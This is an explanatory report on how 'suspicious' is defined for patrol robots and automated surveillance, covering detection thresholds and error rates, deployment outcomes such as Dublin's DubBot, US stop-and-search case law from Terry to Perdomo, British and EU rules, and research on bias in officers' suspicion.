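# How to define "suspicious" for patrol robots and automated surveillance

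## Patrol robots and the steps from a sighting to a police call

Patrol robots move through places such as car parks, shopping centres and railway stations, record them with cameras and other sensors, and pass the recordings to guards or police. Automated surveillance also includes drones and networks of fixed cameras with software that analyses their video. Companies market many of these products as able to pick out suspicious people, vehicles or events without a person watching every screen.

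"Suspicious" has no technical meaning, so someone has to decide which actions and attributes count. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, made this point about Knightscope, the Californian company behind many American patrol robots. A rule that looks for hoods may end up flagging young people of colour, and one that looks for fast movement will flag joggers and pedestrians hurrying through rain.

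A system's suspicion specification is the rule that determines whether a person, vehicle or event warrants attention. The rule can be written, and might read "anyone on the top floor after 11 p.m." It can also be learned by a model that engineers trained on examples, in which case nobody may ever have put it into words. Some machines have no specification because they only carry a camera to wherever a person wants to look.

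### What the machines are and what they decide

*Regulating Police Robots*, by the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, defines a robot broadly as a mechanical object that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. This definition covers wheeled patrol units, four-legged "robot dogs", aerial drones and the tracked machines that bomb squads use. It also covers robots with very different degrees of independence. An operator may steer the robot by remote control; send it to a location, follow its progress and override it when necessary; or set a general goal, such as patrolling a site overnight, which the robot carries out unsupervised.

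This scale applies to each of a robot's tasks, so one robot can sit at several points on it. A robot can drive itself all night, for example, without judging what its camera sees. Product brochures are a poor guide to what a robot does in a given station. In 2023, New York's police leased a Knightscope K5, a person-sized wheeled robot, for the Times Square subway station. StateScoop reported the maker's claim that the K5 uses artificial intelligence to send real-time incident notifications to emergency personnel. NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023), the department's own policy, describes a much simpler device that followed pre-programmed routes and used sensors to avoid collisions. The only alert in the policy was for dangerously high temperatures. The robot used no face recognition, and no video analytics beyond what it needed to steer, so any suspicion about a passenger had to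 come from an officer looking at the video.

Other machines do apply a specification. Isaacs and colleagues mention robots from the company Cobalt that detect an open window or a person in a restricted area, South Korean robots that spot aggressive behaviour, and Chinese robots that compare faces with a database of suspects. Matching a face against a list differs from judging behaviour because whoever put the name on the list had already formed the suspicion. The same is true of number-plate readers, which in Dublin, Ohio, send police real-time alerts for stolen cars, vehicles linked to warrants or missing persons, and other "vehicles of interest", according to the City of Dublin's *Public Safety Technology* page. The city's drones rely on a caller for the suspicion. When a 911 or police call comes in, a drone launches from a rooftop and streams video of the scene to officers.

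Fixed cameras now feed into the same control rooms. Real-time crime-centre software lets police pool very large amounts of data, according to *Flock is catching flak* (Anderson, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR. Some of this software also raises alerts. The police in Redmond, Washington, have connected more than 115 cameras to one such platform, Axon Fusus, according to *Redmond Police secretly implemented AI mass surveillance* (Alvarez, 2026), a critical account in a local outlet. Its Sentry feature checks live video around the clock against rules that the user writes from object types and visual filters such as clothing colour or size. A user could enter "person in blue coat" and receive an alert for everyone who fits, whatever that person is doing. Alvarez does not show that Redmond's officers have used such a rule.

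### One sighting, step by step

Suppose a city runs a patrol robot in a public car park. At 1:40 a.m. it passes a man standing between two cars and bending towards the window of one. He may be a thief, or he may have locked his keys inside.

Before the robot sees him, the city has chosen to send it to this car park at these hours, so people who park elsewhere cannot trigger an alert, whatever they do.

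The first step is *sensing*. The robot may carry ordinary cameras, a thermal camera, microphones or a plate reader, and the choice of sensors limits what can count as suspicious. A thermal camera detects a warm body in the dark but will not show whether the person is holding a key. Some equipment also detects things that are out of sight. EFF noted that Knightscope has advertised that its robots log devices emitting a Wi-Fi signal within nearly 500 feet, including how often each has recently been on site. An operator could treat a phone's third visit in a week as suspicious or as a commuter's routine.

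*Detection* sorts the sensor data into categories such as a person, a vehicle, a person close to a vehicle, or "loitering". The definition of "suspicious" is most open at this step, because someone has to list the categories and decide, for instance, how many seconds of standing still count as loitering. The manufacturer often does this, and the buyer may only choose from preset options.

Detection software commonly attaches a *score* to each finding, say 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score usually measures how strongly the image resembles the examples labelled "loitering" that the software was trained on, so 0.72 doesn't usually mean a 72 percent chance that the man is a thief. The people who chose and labelled those examples have defined suspicion too, probably without thinking of it that way.

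The system then compares the score with a *threshold* and acts if the score is higher. The man triggers an alert if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8. If nobody at the city changes the factory setting, the manufacturer has chosen the threshold for the city.

The *alert* is the system's output when something meets its specification. Its wording matters because "Person stationary beside vehicle for 90 seconds" is an observation that a guard can check against the video, whereas "suspicious person" is a conclusion.

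In *human review*, a guard or an officer looks at the pictures with their own idea of what a car thief looks like. Review can correct an error before it does harm. Isaacs and colleagues describe a case in Chula Vista, California, where police have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. Someone reported a man waving a gun, but the drone's operator saw that it was a lighter and told the officers on their way that he was unarmed. Such review depends on a clear picture, time to look, and an operator willing to contradict the first report.

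The last step is the *response*. The operator can ignore the alert, keep the camera on the man, speak to him through a loudspeaker, send a guard or call the police. An escalation is any step after the alert that brings more attention or force, and in the car park the first one might only be the robot stopping to film. The list of permitted responses is also part of the definition of "suspicious" in practice, since it determines what can happen to a person at a given degree of suspicion. EFF's sharpest warning is that a call to the police can itself end in a death.

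Four quantities describe how well such a chain works, and invented figures for the car park can illustrate them. Suppose that in one month the robot passes 400 people, two of whom are trying to break into cars. It raises alerts on both of them and on 20 of the other 398.

- The base rate is the share of all the people observed who really are doing what the system looks for: 2 in 400, or 0.5 percent.
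- The false alert rate is the share of innocent people who trigger an alert: 20 in 398, or about 5 percent.
- The hit rate is the share of alerts that turn out to be justified: 2 in 22, or about 9 percent.
- The threshold is the setting that moves the last two, because a higher one spares more innocent people and may also miss a thief.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that this robot leaves 95 percent of innocent visitors alone, while a guard who answers its alerts would find an innocent person ten times out of eleven. Both figures can be correct because thefts are so rare.

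### How deployments have gone

Almost no public record of patrol robots contains these quantities. Most of the records concern contracts. Reporters at Proof News, a nonprofit outlet, contacted contract holders and searched news coverage, and found at least 21 security-robot deployments in the United States since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. They published the count in August 2026 in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. A contract can end for reasons unrelated to detection. Salem, Oregon, for example, cited a lack of money. The Times Square pilot expired in 2024 without renewal. San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month and declined a one-year lease; a spokesperson said that it struggled to scan badges and find its way around, and responded poorly to a door alarm.

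In the clearest case, which is very close to the running example, Dublin, Ohio, put a Knightscope robot nicknamed DubBot into its Rock Cress parking garage on July 25, 2025, and ended the programme on May 12, 2026. *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026) reports that in nearly ten months the robot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. The city expected a final cost of $67,548, after a refund that took into account a second robot it had paid for but never deployed. A spokeswoman said the technology "did not fully meet our operational needs".

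Zero incidents could mean that the robot missed thieves, that it deterred them, or that a suburban garage simply has very little crime. No one can tell which without knowing the garage's base rate of crime. The city also installed gate arms and mirrors there after the pilot began, so a before-and-after comparison could not isolate the robot's effect. The same problem arose in Salem, where three robots from the company Daxbot patrolled a downtown parking garage, recording number plates and photographing vehicles that broke the rules. A police sergeant told Proof News that complaints are "drastically down", but he could not say whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices caused the drop.

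Vendors' figures deserve at least as much caution. Knightscope has claimed that its robot in Huntington Park, California, reduced crime reports by 46 percent and increased arrests by 27 percent. Isaacs and colleagues found little evidence that the robot caused these changes, and the city's police chief conceded that he had few examples of arrests it had led to.

Patrol robots have had some successes, mostly around Atlanta. Al Bayan's *روبوتات تطوّق لصوصاً* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, describes robot dogs in a residential car park there that foiled a theft and helped police catch two suspects by watching and surrounding them. WSB-TV's *DeKalb County Police use security robots to assist in murder investigations* (2026) reports that in neighbouring DeKalb County, robots belonging to apartment complexes helped police identify and arrest a murder suspect. Police there do not monitor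 the robots continuously, and staff open the live feed only during qualifying calls for service, after someone has reported trouble. These cases show that a mobile camera can be useful once something has happened, but calculating a hit rate would also require a count of the alerts that produced no result.

### Where the use of robots is growing

The market has grown despite cancelled contracts. Knightscope's *CEO Letter · Q1 2026* (2026) reports 434 clients in 42 US states and more than 10,000 "Machines & Agents in Network", a category that should not be read as a count of patrol robots. The company has also bought a human guard firm and now sells guards and robots together.

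Much of the growth in police robots is in machines that stream video and leave the judgement to people. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, the robot dog from Boston Dynamics. Spot can run some missions by itself, but in police work an operator guides it from a tablet while watching its live feed, typically at an armed standoff or a chemical spill, where the danger is already obvious. The NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) says that the department's own robot dog also sends live video and sound to trained staff. *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (Wardwell and Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that the driverless patrol cars Raleigh, North Carolina, is considering would follow preset downtown routes and stream live video to the police department's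 crime centre. As described, the cars would not decide who is suspicious.

Miami-Dade County's driverless patrol vehicle may go further. The Drive's *Miami is testing a self driving police car that can launch drones* reports, with some irony, that its promoters promise "AI-driven analytics" and real-time crime data alongside the self-driving system. It is unclear from that phrase what the analytics would flag. The trade site Police1 describes such vehicles as mobile extensions of crime centres that send back both video and analytics. A buyer would want to know whether the flags come from the analytics or from people watching the video.

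Systems that raise alerts themselves are easier to find in East Asia. At a policing trade fair in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2026, the company ROBOTIS AI showed a patrol robot designed to detect loitering, fighting and collapse with a thermal camera and video analysis, and to relay announcements or an officer's voice through a speaker. The company told Kim (2026, *CCTV가 위험 감지하고 로봇이 순찰…AI로 진화하는 치안 현장*) that an earlier model is already in use at the Goyang police station. A person lying on the ground is visible and probably needs help whatever the reason, but loitering differs from waiting only in the person's purpose, which a camera can't record. Another exhibitor, Innodep, is developing camera software to protect stalking victims and supervise people with electronic ankle tags. The software is designed to detect a person who repeatedly appears near a victim, or a tagged person who goes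 out at an unusual hour or stays in one place for a long time.

The visible deployments in China concern traffic. The country's wheeled traffic robots have no gun and no power of arrest, according to Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). Zhang's *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot monitored intersections, patrolled and issued warnings about traffic violations at the marathon on November 1, 2026. Traffic violations are comparatively easy to specify for such a machine because the law already describes the forbidden act and most of it is visible from outside.

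### What a specification has to settle

The man between the two cars has broken no rule that a camera could detect. If the city wants its robot to react to him, it has to specify which observable facts trigger an alert, at which places and hours they count, what score an alert must exceed, who checks the pictures, and what that person may do next. If the police then stop him, the officer will need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to crime, and a score alone is unlikely to supply them. Enough alerts must be correct that the guard who receives them still has reason to answer them. A man in a hood and a man in a suit who bend towards the same window for the same 90 seconds should be equally likely to trigger an alert. What must a specification contain for its alerts to be lawful, accurate and even-handed?

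## What the law demands before suspicion justifies a stop

In the United States, a city needs no legal suspicion to film people in public. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and watching a public place is generally neither. Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, notes that police can therefore run prediction software on public material without meeting any standard of suspicion. The main limit is on the scale of surveillance. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that Baltimore's police conducted a search when they used aerial recordings of most of the city to retrace people's movements.

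An officer may approach someone and ask what he is doing, and the person may decline to answer and leave. The law becomes much stricter once the officer restrains his freedom to walk away, because that is a seizure. Holding him briefly requires reasonable suspicion, and arresting him requires probable cause, which requires stronger evidence. An alert can therefore be a lawful reason to look at someone without giving the police the right to stop him.

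### Facts that an officer can state

The standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, noticed two men on a street corner one afternoon in 1963. He could not say what first caught his attention, only that "they didn't look right to me". He then watched for 10 to 12 minutes while they took turns walking past the same shop window, looking in and returning to confer. They made about a dozen trips. Suspecting a robbery, he stopped them and a third man, patted them down and found two revolvers.

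The Court upheld the search. Each act was perhaps innocent in itself, but together they gave McFadden reason to investigate. The Court gave weight to "specific and articulable facts", meaning observations that an officer can describe and a judge can assess, but not to a "hunch". Judges ask whether the stop was justified when it began and whether what followed stayed within that justification. A pat-down also requires a reasonable belief that the person is armed and dangerous.

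McFadden's first impression resembles the output of a learned model that returns a score without reasons. His later observations could go into a written specification, such as "same person passes same window six times in 12 minutes", and a camera would probably count the passes more reliably than he did. But the count alone doesn't suggest a robbery. McFadden inferred one from his 39 years of police experience, and someone has to supply that inference for a machine too.

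Justice Douglas, dissenting, objected that nothing McFadden saw pointed to carrying concealed weapons, the crime charged. He wrote that there would have been probable cause if the charge had been loitering. A loitering detector detects a crime only where loitering is illegal, and American cities have struggled to write loitering laws. In *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that defined loitering as remaining in one place "with no apparent purpose", because it left the police too free to decide whom it covered. A vendor's "loitering" category has much the same problem if it comes with no further definition.

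### The particular person and the whole picture

Later decisions added two demands. *United States v. Cortez* (1981) requires "a particularized and objective basis" for suspecting the specific person stopped. *United States v. Arvizu* (2002) requires judges to weigh the totality of the circumstances, meaning everything the officer knew, taken together. Details that are innocent on their own can therefore add up to suspicion, but the officer must also count details that suggest innocence.

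Police can consider an area's crime record, but a person's presence there isn't enough to justify a stop. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), police stopped a man in an alley in a neighbourhood that drug users frequented. The Court found no reasonable suspicion because he was behaving like other pedestrians there. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), a man in an area known for drug dealing ran when he saw the police, and the Court held that the area and the flight together were enough. A garage's record of break-ins can therefore support an alert about someone who tries door handles, but it doesn't justify suspecting an ordinary visitor. Flight is harder for a robot to identify because the Court was concerned with evasion, not just speed, and a camera may not show whether someone is running from an officer or towards a train.

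Automated alerts share a problem with anonymous tips, because in both cases the officer acts on a report from a source that nobody can question on the spot. Two Court decisions address such tips. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller said that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Police searched someone who fit the description and found a gun. The Court ruled the search unlawful because an accurate description helps police find a person but gives them no reason to believe the accusation. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the Court accepted an anonymous emergency call from a driver who said that a particular truck had just run her off the road. The Court noted that she claimed to have seen the act herself, reported it at once, and used a system that can trace callers. Software that finds every "person in blue coat" can match a description, as the caller's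 tip in *J.L.* did, but a match alone does not justify a stop.

Drug-detection dogs are a closer analogy. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected the Florida courts' rule that police must always produce a dog's field record, including its false alerts. If a genuine organisation has tested and certified the dog in controlled conditions, a judge may presume that its alert is reliable, but the defendant must have a chance to challenge the test or show that this dog performs badly. Justice Kagan noted that field records can mislead because nobody learns of the drugs a dog missed. A patrol robot's field records have the same gap, because they don't show the thieves it failed to detect.

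Vendors could take only limited comfort from *Harris*, because a drug dog responds to the smell of an illegal substance, while a loitering detector responds to standing still, which is legal. A certificate showing that the detector recognises standing still 99 percent of the time would not establish that standing still indicates theft.

### Databases and pretexts

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) is the most favourable precedent for automated suspicion. A deputy sheriff ran a pickup truck's number plate through a state database and learned that the registered owner's licence had been revoked. He saw no traffic offence and did not try to identify the driver. He assumed, correctly, that the owner was driving, and stopped the truck.

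Eight of the nine justices upheld the stop. Justice Thomas wrote that officers may rely on probabilities and common sense, and that the inference need not come from police training. He cited research showing that 75 percent of drivers with suspended or revoked licences keep driving. The decision is narrow and holds only while the officer knows nothing that contradicts the inference. If the officer knows the owner is a man in his mid-sixties but sees a woman in her mid-twenties driving, there is no reasonable suspicion. Thomas also denied that the ruling would allow stops based on a demographic profile, because the deputy suspected a specific individual of a specific crime.

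A plate reader could have produced the same alert without the deputy, if it read the plate correctly. In San Francisco in 2009, a reader misread one digit on Denise Green's plate and matched it to a stolen vehicle. Officers held her at gunpoint, although the stolen vehicle was a truck and hers was a sedan. In 2014 a federal appeals court sent her case to a jury, which could find the stop unreasonable because no one had checked the plate by eye. Under these two cases, a database match can supply suspicion, but an officer may not be able to rely on it if they could easily have seen that it was wrong.

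*Whren v. United States* (1996) weakens all of these protections. The Court held that an officer who sees a traffic violation may stop the car even if the officer's real motive is something else. Anyone who claims the motive was racial must rely on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and a violation of that guarantee is hard to prove in a single case. Police who receive a weak alert about a driver can therefore wait until they see a violation such as a broken tail light, and they need not mention the alert in their report.

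### Race and ethnicity as factors

In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Border Patrol stopped a car because its occupants appeared to be of Mexican ancestry. The Supreme Court held that apparent ancestry alone could not justify the stop, even near the border, because many citizens share that appearance. But it let ancestry count as one relevant factor among others in immigration stops, and a dispute in Los Angeles now centres on that concession.

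In July 2025 a federal district court in Los Angeles barred immigration agents from stopping people based solely on one or more of four factors: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, presence at places such as bus stops and car washes, and type of work. In September the U.S. Supreme Court suspended that order in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025) while the government appealed. The majority gave no reasons. Justice Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, repeated that ethnicity alone is not enough, but he thought the circumstances together could amount to reasonable suspicion in a region where about 10 percent of people were present illegally. He also doubted that the plaintiffs had the right to seek such an order, so the suspension may not have depended on the meaning of suspicion.

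Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, applied a test from an earlier drug-courier case and answered that the four factors describe "a very large category of presumably innocent" people. She noted that the government cited no source for its 10 percent figure, and that nearly 47 percent of the district's population identifies as Hispanic or Latino.

Border Criminologies' *Whose Common Sense?* (2025), a critical essay, describes Kavanaugh's opinion as non-precedential, so lower courts need not follow it. He sounded different in a December 2025 footnote to *Trump v. Illinois*, where he wrote that officers "must not make interior immigration stops or arrests based on race or ethnicity" (quoted in Raw Story's *Legal expert slams Supreme Court Justice*). Epps's *More thoughts on Justice Kavanaugh's views on race* (2025) discusses the suggestion that the word "interior" reconciles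 the two statements by leaving the border area under a looser rule.

The Los Angeles case then returned with much more evidence. Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong found that the plaintiffs would probably prove a policy of stopping people just because they look Latino, or Latino and working class (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, October 23, 2026). According to Matthews's *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* (2026), the judge relied on body-camera footage, text messages containing slurs, and evidence of patrols without specific targets. The government had told her that it trains agents to follow the law, but she found that agents do not follow it in practice.

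Her order covers seven counties and exempts ports of entry and checkpoints. Agents must consider the totality of the circumstances and may not stop someone solely for appearing Latino and low-income or working class (MyNewsLA, *Federal Judge Grants Injunction Against DHS from Conducting Stops without Suspicion*, 2026). The ruling is preliminary, and the government has appealed. A related order limiting warrantless arrests in California's Central Valley was on hold by September (Bennett and Barajas, *For Central Valley farmworkers, a court order brought calm*, 2026). Activists in New York have challenged the same kind of stop (Pinder, *Calif. judge cites 'mountain of evidence' ICE racially profiled Latinos*, 2026).

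A city that based its suspicion specification on the looser reading of *Perdomo* would be relying on one justice's view of immigration stops, in an area of law that may change again within months. A city could also easily reproduce the disputed factors by accident. Software that lets users write rules based on clothing and location can flag people in work clothes near a bus stop at dawn without anyone entering an ethnicity.

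### The British and European rules

Police in England and Wales work under a stricter written rule, Code A of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which governs stop and search. The officer must genuinely suspect that a search will find a prohibited or stolen item, and the suspicion must be reasonable, with an objective basis in facts, information or intelligence. The officer's reasons cannot include physical appearance, protected characteristics (such as race, age and religion), a known previous conviction, or generalisations about which groups commit crime.

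The main exception is a description of a particular suspect. Otherwise the code excludes these factors even in combination with others, whereas *Brignoni-Ponce* allows ancestry to count alongside other factors in an immigration stop. A machine's score should therefore not use age, skin colour or criminal record at all, because an officer who acts on the score may unknowingly be acting on them. The first condition also requires the officer to personally suspect something. An officer who stopped someone only because a screen turned red, without any belief about what a search would find, would not meet it.

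The European Union regulates the software as well as the stop. Article 5 of its AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

The word "solely" limits the ban considerably, and forecasts about places generally fall outside it too. It is less clear whether the ban covers behavioural alerts, because the Act uses the definition of profiling from data-protection law, which includes automated evaluation of a person's behaviour, location or movements. An alert that labels someone a "probable thief" based only on these might be banned. An alert that reads "person stationary beside vehicle for 90 seconds" is much safer because it makes no prediction about the person.

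The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Systems that assess the risk of offending on a wider basis count as "high-risk" when police use them, and are subject to duties on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for those duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for this group. A buyer therefore needs to check which date applies.

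### Whether the standard is a number

American judges have declined to say what probability of crime amounts to reasonable suspicion, though a designer setting a numerical threshold would want to know. The Supreme Court has called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". In *Glover*, Justice Thomas gave only an upper limit, writing that reasonable suspicion falls considerably short of 51 percent accuracy.

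Judges differ widely on how much certainty the law requires. In a 1981 survey reported by Simmons, C.M.A. McCauliff asked 166 federal judges to express reasonable suspicion and probable cause as percentages. For reasonable suspicion, 15 percent of the judges chose a threshold of 10 percent, 20 percent chose 20 percent, 30 percent chose 30 percent, and another 32 percent chose 40, 50 or 60 percent. The average was about 30 percent. For probable cause, answers ranged from 10 to 90 percent and averaged 44.5 percent. Many judges refused to answer because they regarded the standards as qualitative.

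The imaginary car-park robot's hit rate of 9 percent is below even the lowest common answer in the survey. A robot whose alerts were right a quarter of the time would satisfy little more than a third of the judges. The survey is old and asked for abstract opinions, so it can't predict a ruling, but it shows how much a suspect's treatment could depend on which judge hears the case.

Simmons thinks that courts should express legal standards such as probable cause as numerical probabilities. Vague standards, he argues, produce vague testimony about "high crime" areas and nervous gestures, and they leave officers unsure whether a stop is legal when they make it. They also prevent anyone from judging a whole programme. If police find contraband in 32 percent of the cars they search on probable cause, nobody can say whether that rate is high enough to satisfy the law. Vague standards made sense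 when officers on the street had no way to calculate a probability, but software can now calculate one. Simmons cites research in which statistical predictions were on average 10 percent more accurate than human judgement.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr raises the most practical objection, which concerns search warrants. A judge who reads a warrant application sees only the facts that the police chose to include. Judges can now refuse a warrant when they sense that something is missing, but under a 40 percent rule they would calculate from the selected facts and suppress that doubt. Kerr imagines a sound study showing that 60 percent of Harvard's dormitory rooms contain illegal drugs, and an officer who uses it to request a warrant for one room. The figure exceeds 40 percent, but a sensible judge would still ask why the officer chose that room.

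Simmons replies that Kerr's example shows the need for evidence about the particular room, which a numerical rule could also require. That answers the dormitory case but not the concern about selection, which applies strongly to machines. An alert lists the features that triggered it. It usually won't include the fact that the same man paid for parking ten minutes earlier, unless someone designed the system to look for that.

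A minimum hit rate would be a good way to judge a system over thousands of alerts, and Simmons's case for numbers is strongest there. As the only test for a single stop, it would permit too much. Suppose, using the Los Angeles figures, that 10 percent of the region's people are present illegally, that 47 percent are Latino, and, to take the extreme case, that everyone present illegally is Latino. About 21 percent of Latino residents (10 in 47) would then be present illegally. A 20 percent standard would let agents stop any Latino resident on sight, which *Brignoni-Ponce* forbids.

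### Whether an alert alone can suffice

This result raises an old complaint that statistics describe groups and can never create suspicion of an individual. If 60 percent of the people in a building have drugs, police still may not arrest everyone who lives there. Justice Kagan wrote in her *Glover* concurrence that aggregate statistics cannot substitute for individualized suspicion, and Justice Sotomayor quoted that line against the government in *Perdomo*.

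Every inference about a person draws on experience of other people. McFadden suspected robbery because earlier robbers had studied shop windows. In a 1989 airport case, the Supreme Court counted a cash payment against a traveller because most business travellers pay by card or cheque. If suspicion could not rest on generalisations, officers could not suspect anyone. The law seems to require that the generalisation concern something the person did. Simmons draws the same line between who a person is and what the person does. He would have police software refuse to find reasonable suspicion, however high a percentage it calculates, unless specific actions contributed significantly to the result.

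Jane Bambauer, another legal scholar, offers a measurable alternative. She defines individualised suspicion through the "hassle rate", the share of innocent people whom a practice subjects to a search. This is close to a false alert rate, but it counts searches instead of alerts. The building case is troubling by this measure because every innocent resident would be searched. A low hassle rate would not be enough by itself, though. In a town with very few Latino residents, a rule that targeted them would affect only a small share of all innocent people but would still be based on ancestry. A specification therefore needs both a low false alert rate and a trigger based on conduct.

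Courts have long accepted prediction as a basis for searches and stops. Ferguson observes in *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012) that a search warrant rests on a prediction that contraband will be in a certain place, and an investigative stop on a prediction that someone is committing a crime or is about to. Forecasting software fits that tradition but also strains it. In later work, Ferguson asked judges to require a direct link between a suspect's past data and the conduct police observe.

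Simmons finds that too strict. He imagines a study showing that people convicted of child abuse are 35 percent more likely than others to commit burglary, and he would let software count the conviction even though no logic connects the two crimes. Ferguson's position is more persuasive for street stops. An officer who can't explain why a fact matters can hardly give it as a reason for the stop, and British police could not use the conviction at all.

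Michael Rich argues most directly that an alert alone can never establish suspicion. *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016) examines software trained on government data to pick out likely offenders. Such software takes over a step that only people used to perform, deciding whether established facts add up to suspicion. Rich argues that it can't complete that step because the law requires considering the totality of the circumstances, and a program uses only the inputs its designers gave it.

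In his example, a system sees a man approach several strangers and hand something to each, and it reports probable drug dealing. When an officer arrives, the man does not react to the uniform, and a stranger he has just met drops a church flyer on the pavement. Any person would understand at once that the man is handing out flyers, but the program can't take the flyer into account because it has no input for it.

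Simmons replies that no police officer considers everything either, and that software can weigh hundreds of factors, including signs of innocence if its designers add them. He reads "totality" as forbidding rigid checklists, not as requiring omniscience, and he is probably right. Newer models also weaken Rich's premise, because a model that describes whole scenes in words might well notice the flyer. Rich's practical point still holds, because an officer who sees the flyer can't ignore it. Under *Glover*, a single contrary fact can remove suspicion, and the officer on the scene will often be the first to learn it.

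An alert can sometimes be enough to justify a stop as soon as it arrives, most clearly when there is a verified match between the vehicle and a record that itself indicates an offence. Behavioural alerts are much weaker. "Person stationary beside vehicle" could justify a look, and perhaps a question, but an officer would need more to hold the man, such as seeing him try the handles of three cars.

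### When a private guard acts

Shopping centres, landlords and car-park operators use many patrol robots. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a private guard needs no reasonable suspicion to answer an alert, walk over and ask questions. The property owner may usually tell a visitor to leave, subject to anti-discrimination laws.

A guard has less power than a police officer to detain people. American law gives guards no general equivalent of the *Terry* stop, so they must rely on state rules about citizen's arrest or on the shopkeeper's privilege, which lets shops briefly detain suspected thieves. In California, a citizen's arrest for a felony is generally lawful only if a felony was actually committed, so a guard who makes an honest mistake can be sued for false imprisonment. An operator that lets guards detain people based on automated alerts risks such a lawsuit whenever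 a false alert leads to a detention.

The constitutional rules can still apply if a private guard acts at the direction of the police or holds police powers. In *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964), the Supreme Court treated an amusement park's guard as acting for the state because the county sheriff had deputised him. A city that places its own robot in a public garage and hires a security firm to answer the alerts could face a similar argument that the firm's guards act for the state.

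More often the guard calls the police, who receive the alert as a tip. A named guard who describes what he saw is more credible than an anonymous caller, and the officers can use the facts he gives them. If he reports only that the robot flagged someone as suspicious, they will have to find their own reasons for a stop.

### The legal elements as requirements on a machine

The table translates these rules into requirements. "No" marks an element that no machine output can meet alone.

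| Legal element | Requirement on the machine and its operator | Can the output meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, articulable facts | The alert states the acts, place and time, and attaches the video. A bare score or the label "suspicious" does not count. | Yes, if it reports observations |
| Suspicion of a particular person | The trigger includes conduct, or a verified record, that sets this person or vehicle apart from most others there. | Sometimes |
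| Link to a crime | The specification names the suspected offence and explains why the observed facts point to it. | Only for a verified match to a record of an offence |
| Totality of the circumstances | The system records signs of innocence, and the officer adds what is visible on arrival and can cancel the alert. | No |
| Reliability of the source | The operator holds test results from realistic conditions and can disclose them to the defence. | No |
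| Accuracy of a database match | The alert shows the plate image and vehicle description, and an officer compares them with the vehicle. | No |
| Limits on race and other personal characteristics | These characteristics and their proxies do not trigger alerts, except in a description of a specific suspect. | No, since showing this takes tests across many alerts |
| Pat-down for weapons | An officer has separate grounds to believe that the person is armed and dangerous. | No |
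| The officer's own suspicion (England and Wales) | The alert gives the officer enough detail to form a genuine belief about what a search would find. | No |
| No crime prediction solely from profiling (EU) | A person assesses objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. | No |

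## How bias gets into human suspicion and its records

A city that finds it hard to put the grounds for suspicion into words might instead collect thousands of past cases in which officers, guards or camera operators found someone suspicious, and train a model to pick out similar people. The model would copy whatever had drawn their attention, including influences they weren't aware of. Researchers have sat beside officers and camera operators and observed how they became suspicious of people, and their findings give a fair idea of what such a model would learn.

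### Officers on patrol

In 2002, student observers rode with 49 police officers in Savannah, Georgia, on 132 eight-hour shifts. When an officer seemed to notice someone, for example by doing a double take, the observer later asked what had caught the officer's eye. *Police Officers' Decision Making and Discretion* (Alpert, Dunham and colleagues, 2004) reports that suspicion was fairly rare. Officers became suspicious 174 times, and on 60 of the shifts they never did.

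Officers gave the person's behaviour as the main reason for suspicion in 66 percent of the cases, most often a traffic violation, an attempt to avoid the police, or nervousness. The main reason was information such as a bulletin about a stolen car in 18 percent, time and place in nearly 10 percent, and appearance in nearly 6 percent. Officers stopped the person in 103 of the 174 cases. Once suspicious, they were about as likely to stop white people as Black people.

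That last result is reassuring about stops, but it doesn't show whether officers were even-handed in choosing whom to suspect. Black people made up 71 percent of those who aroused suspicion, but that figure has to be compared with the mix of people the officers drove past. Alpert, MacDonald and Dunham used the Savannah observations in a later article to compare the grounds for suspicion. According to the summary in *Following the Script* (Fagan and Geller, 2015), officers were more likely to suspect members of minorities because of location, companions or appearance, and relied more on behaviour when they suspected white people.

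Some of the officers' working rules show how this can happen without open hostility. Several said they noticed people who looked out of place, and their usual example was a white person in a Black neighbourhood. Another officer thought all-black clothing meant someone was up to no good. A model given both location and appearance could easily learn the first rule and would then treat the same person as normal on one street and suspicious on the next. Ethnographic research in England and Wales also found that officers rely on categories and stereotypes to make sense of new situations, which concentrates their attention on socially marginal people.

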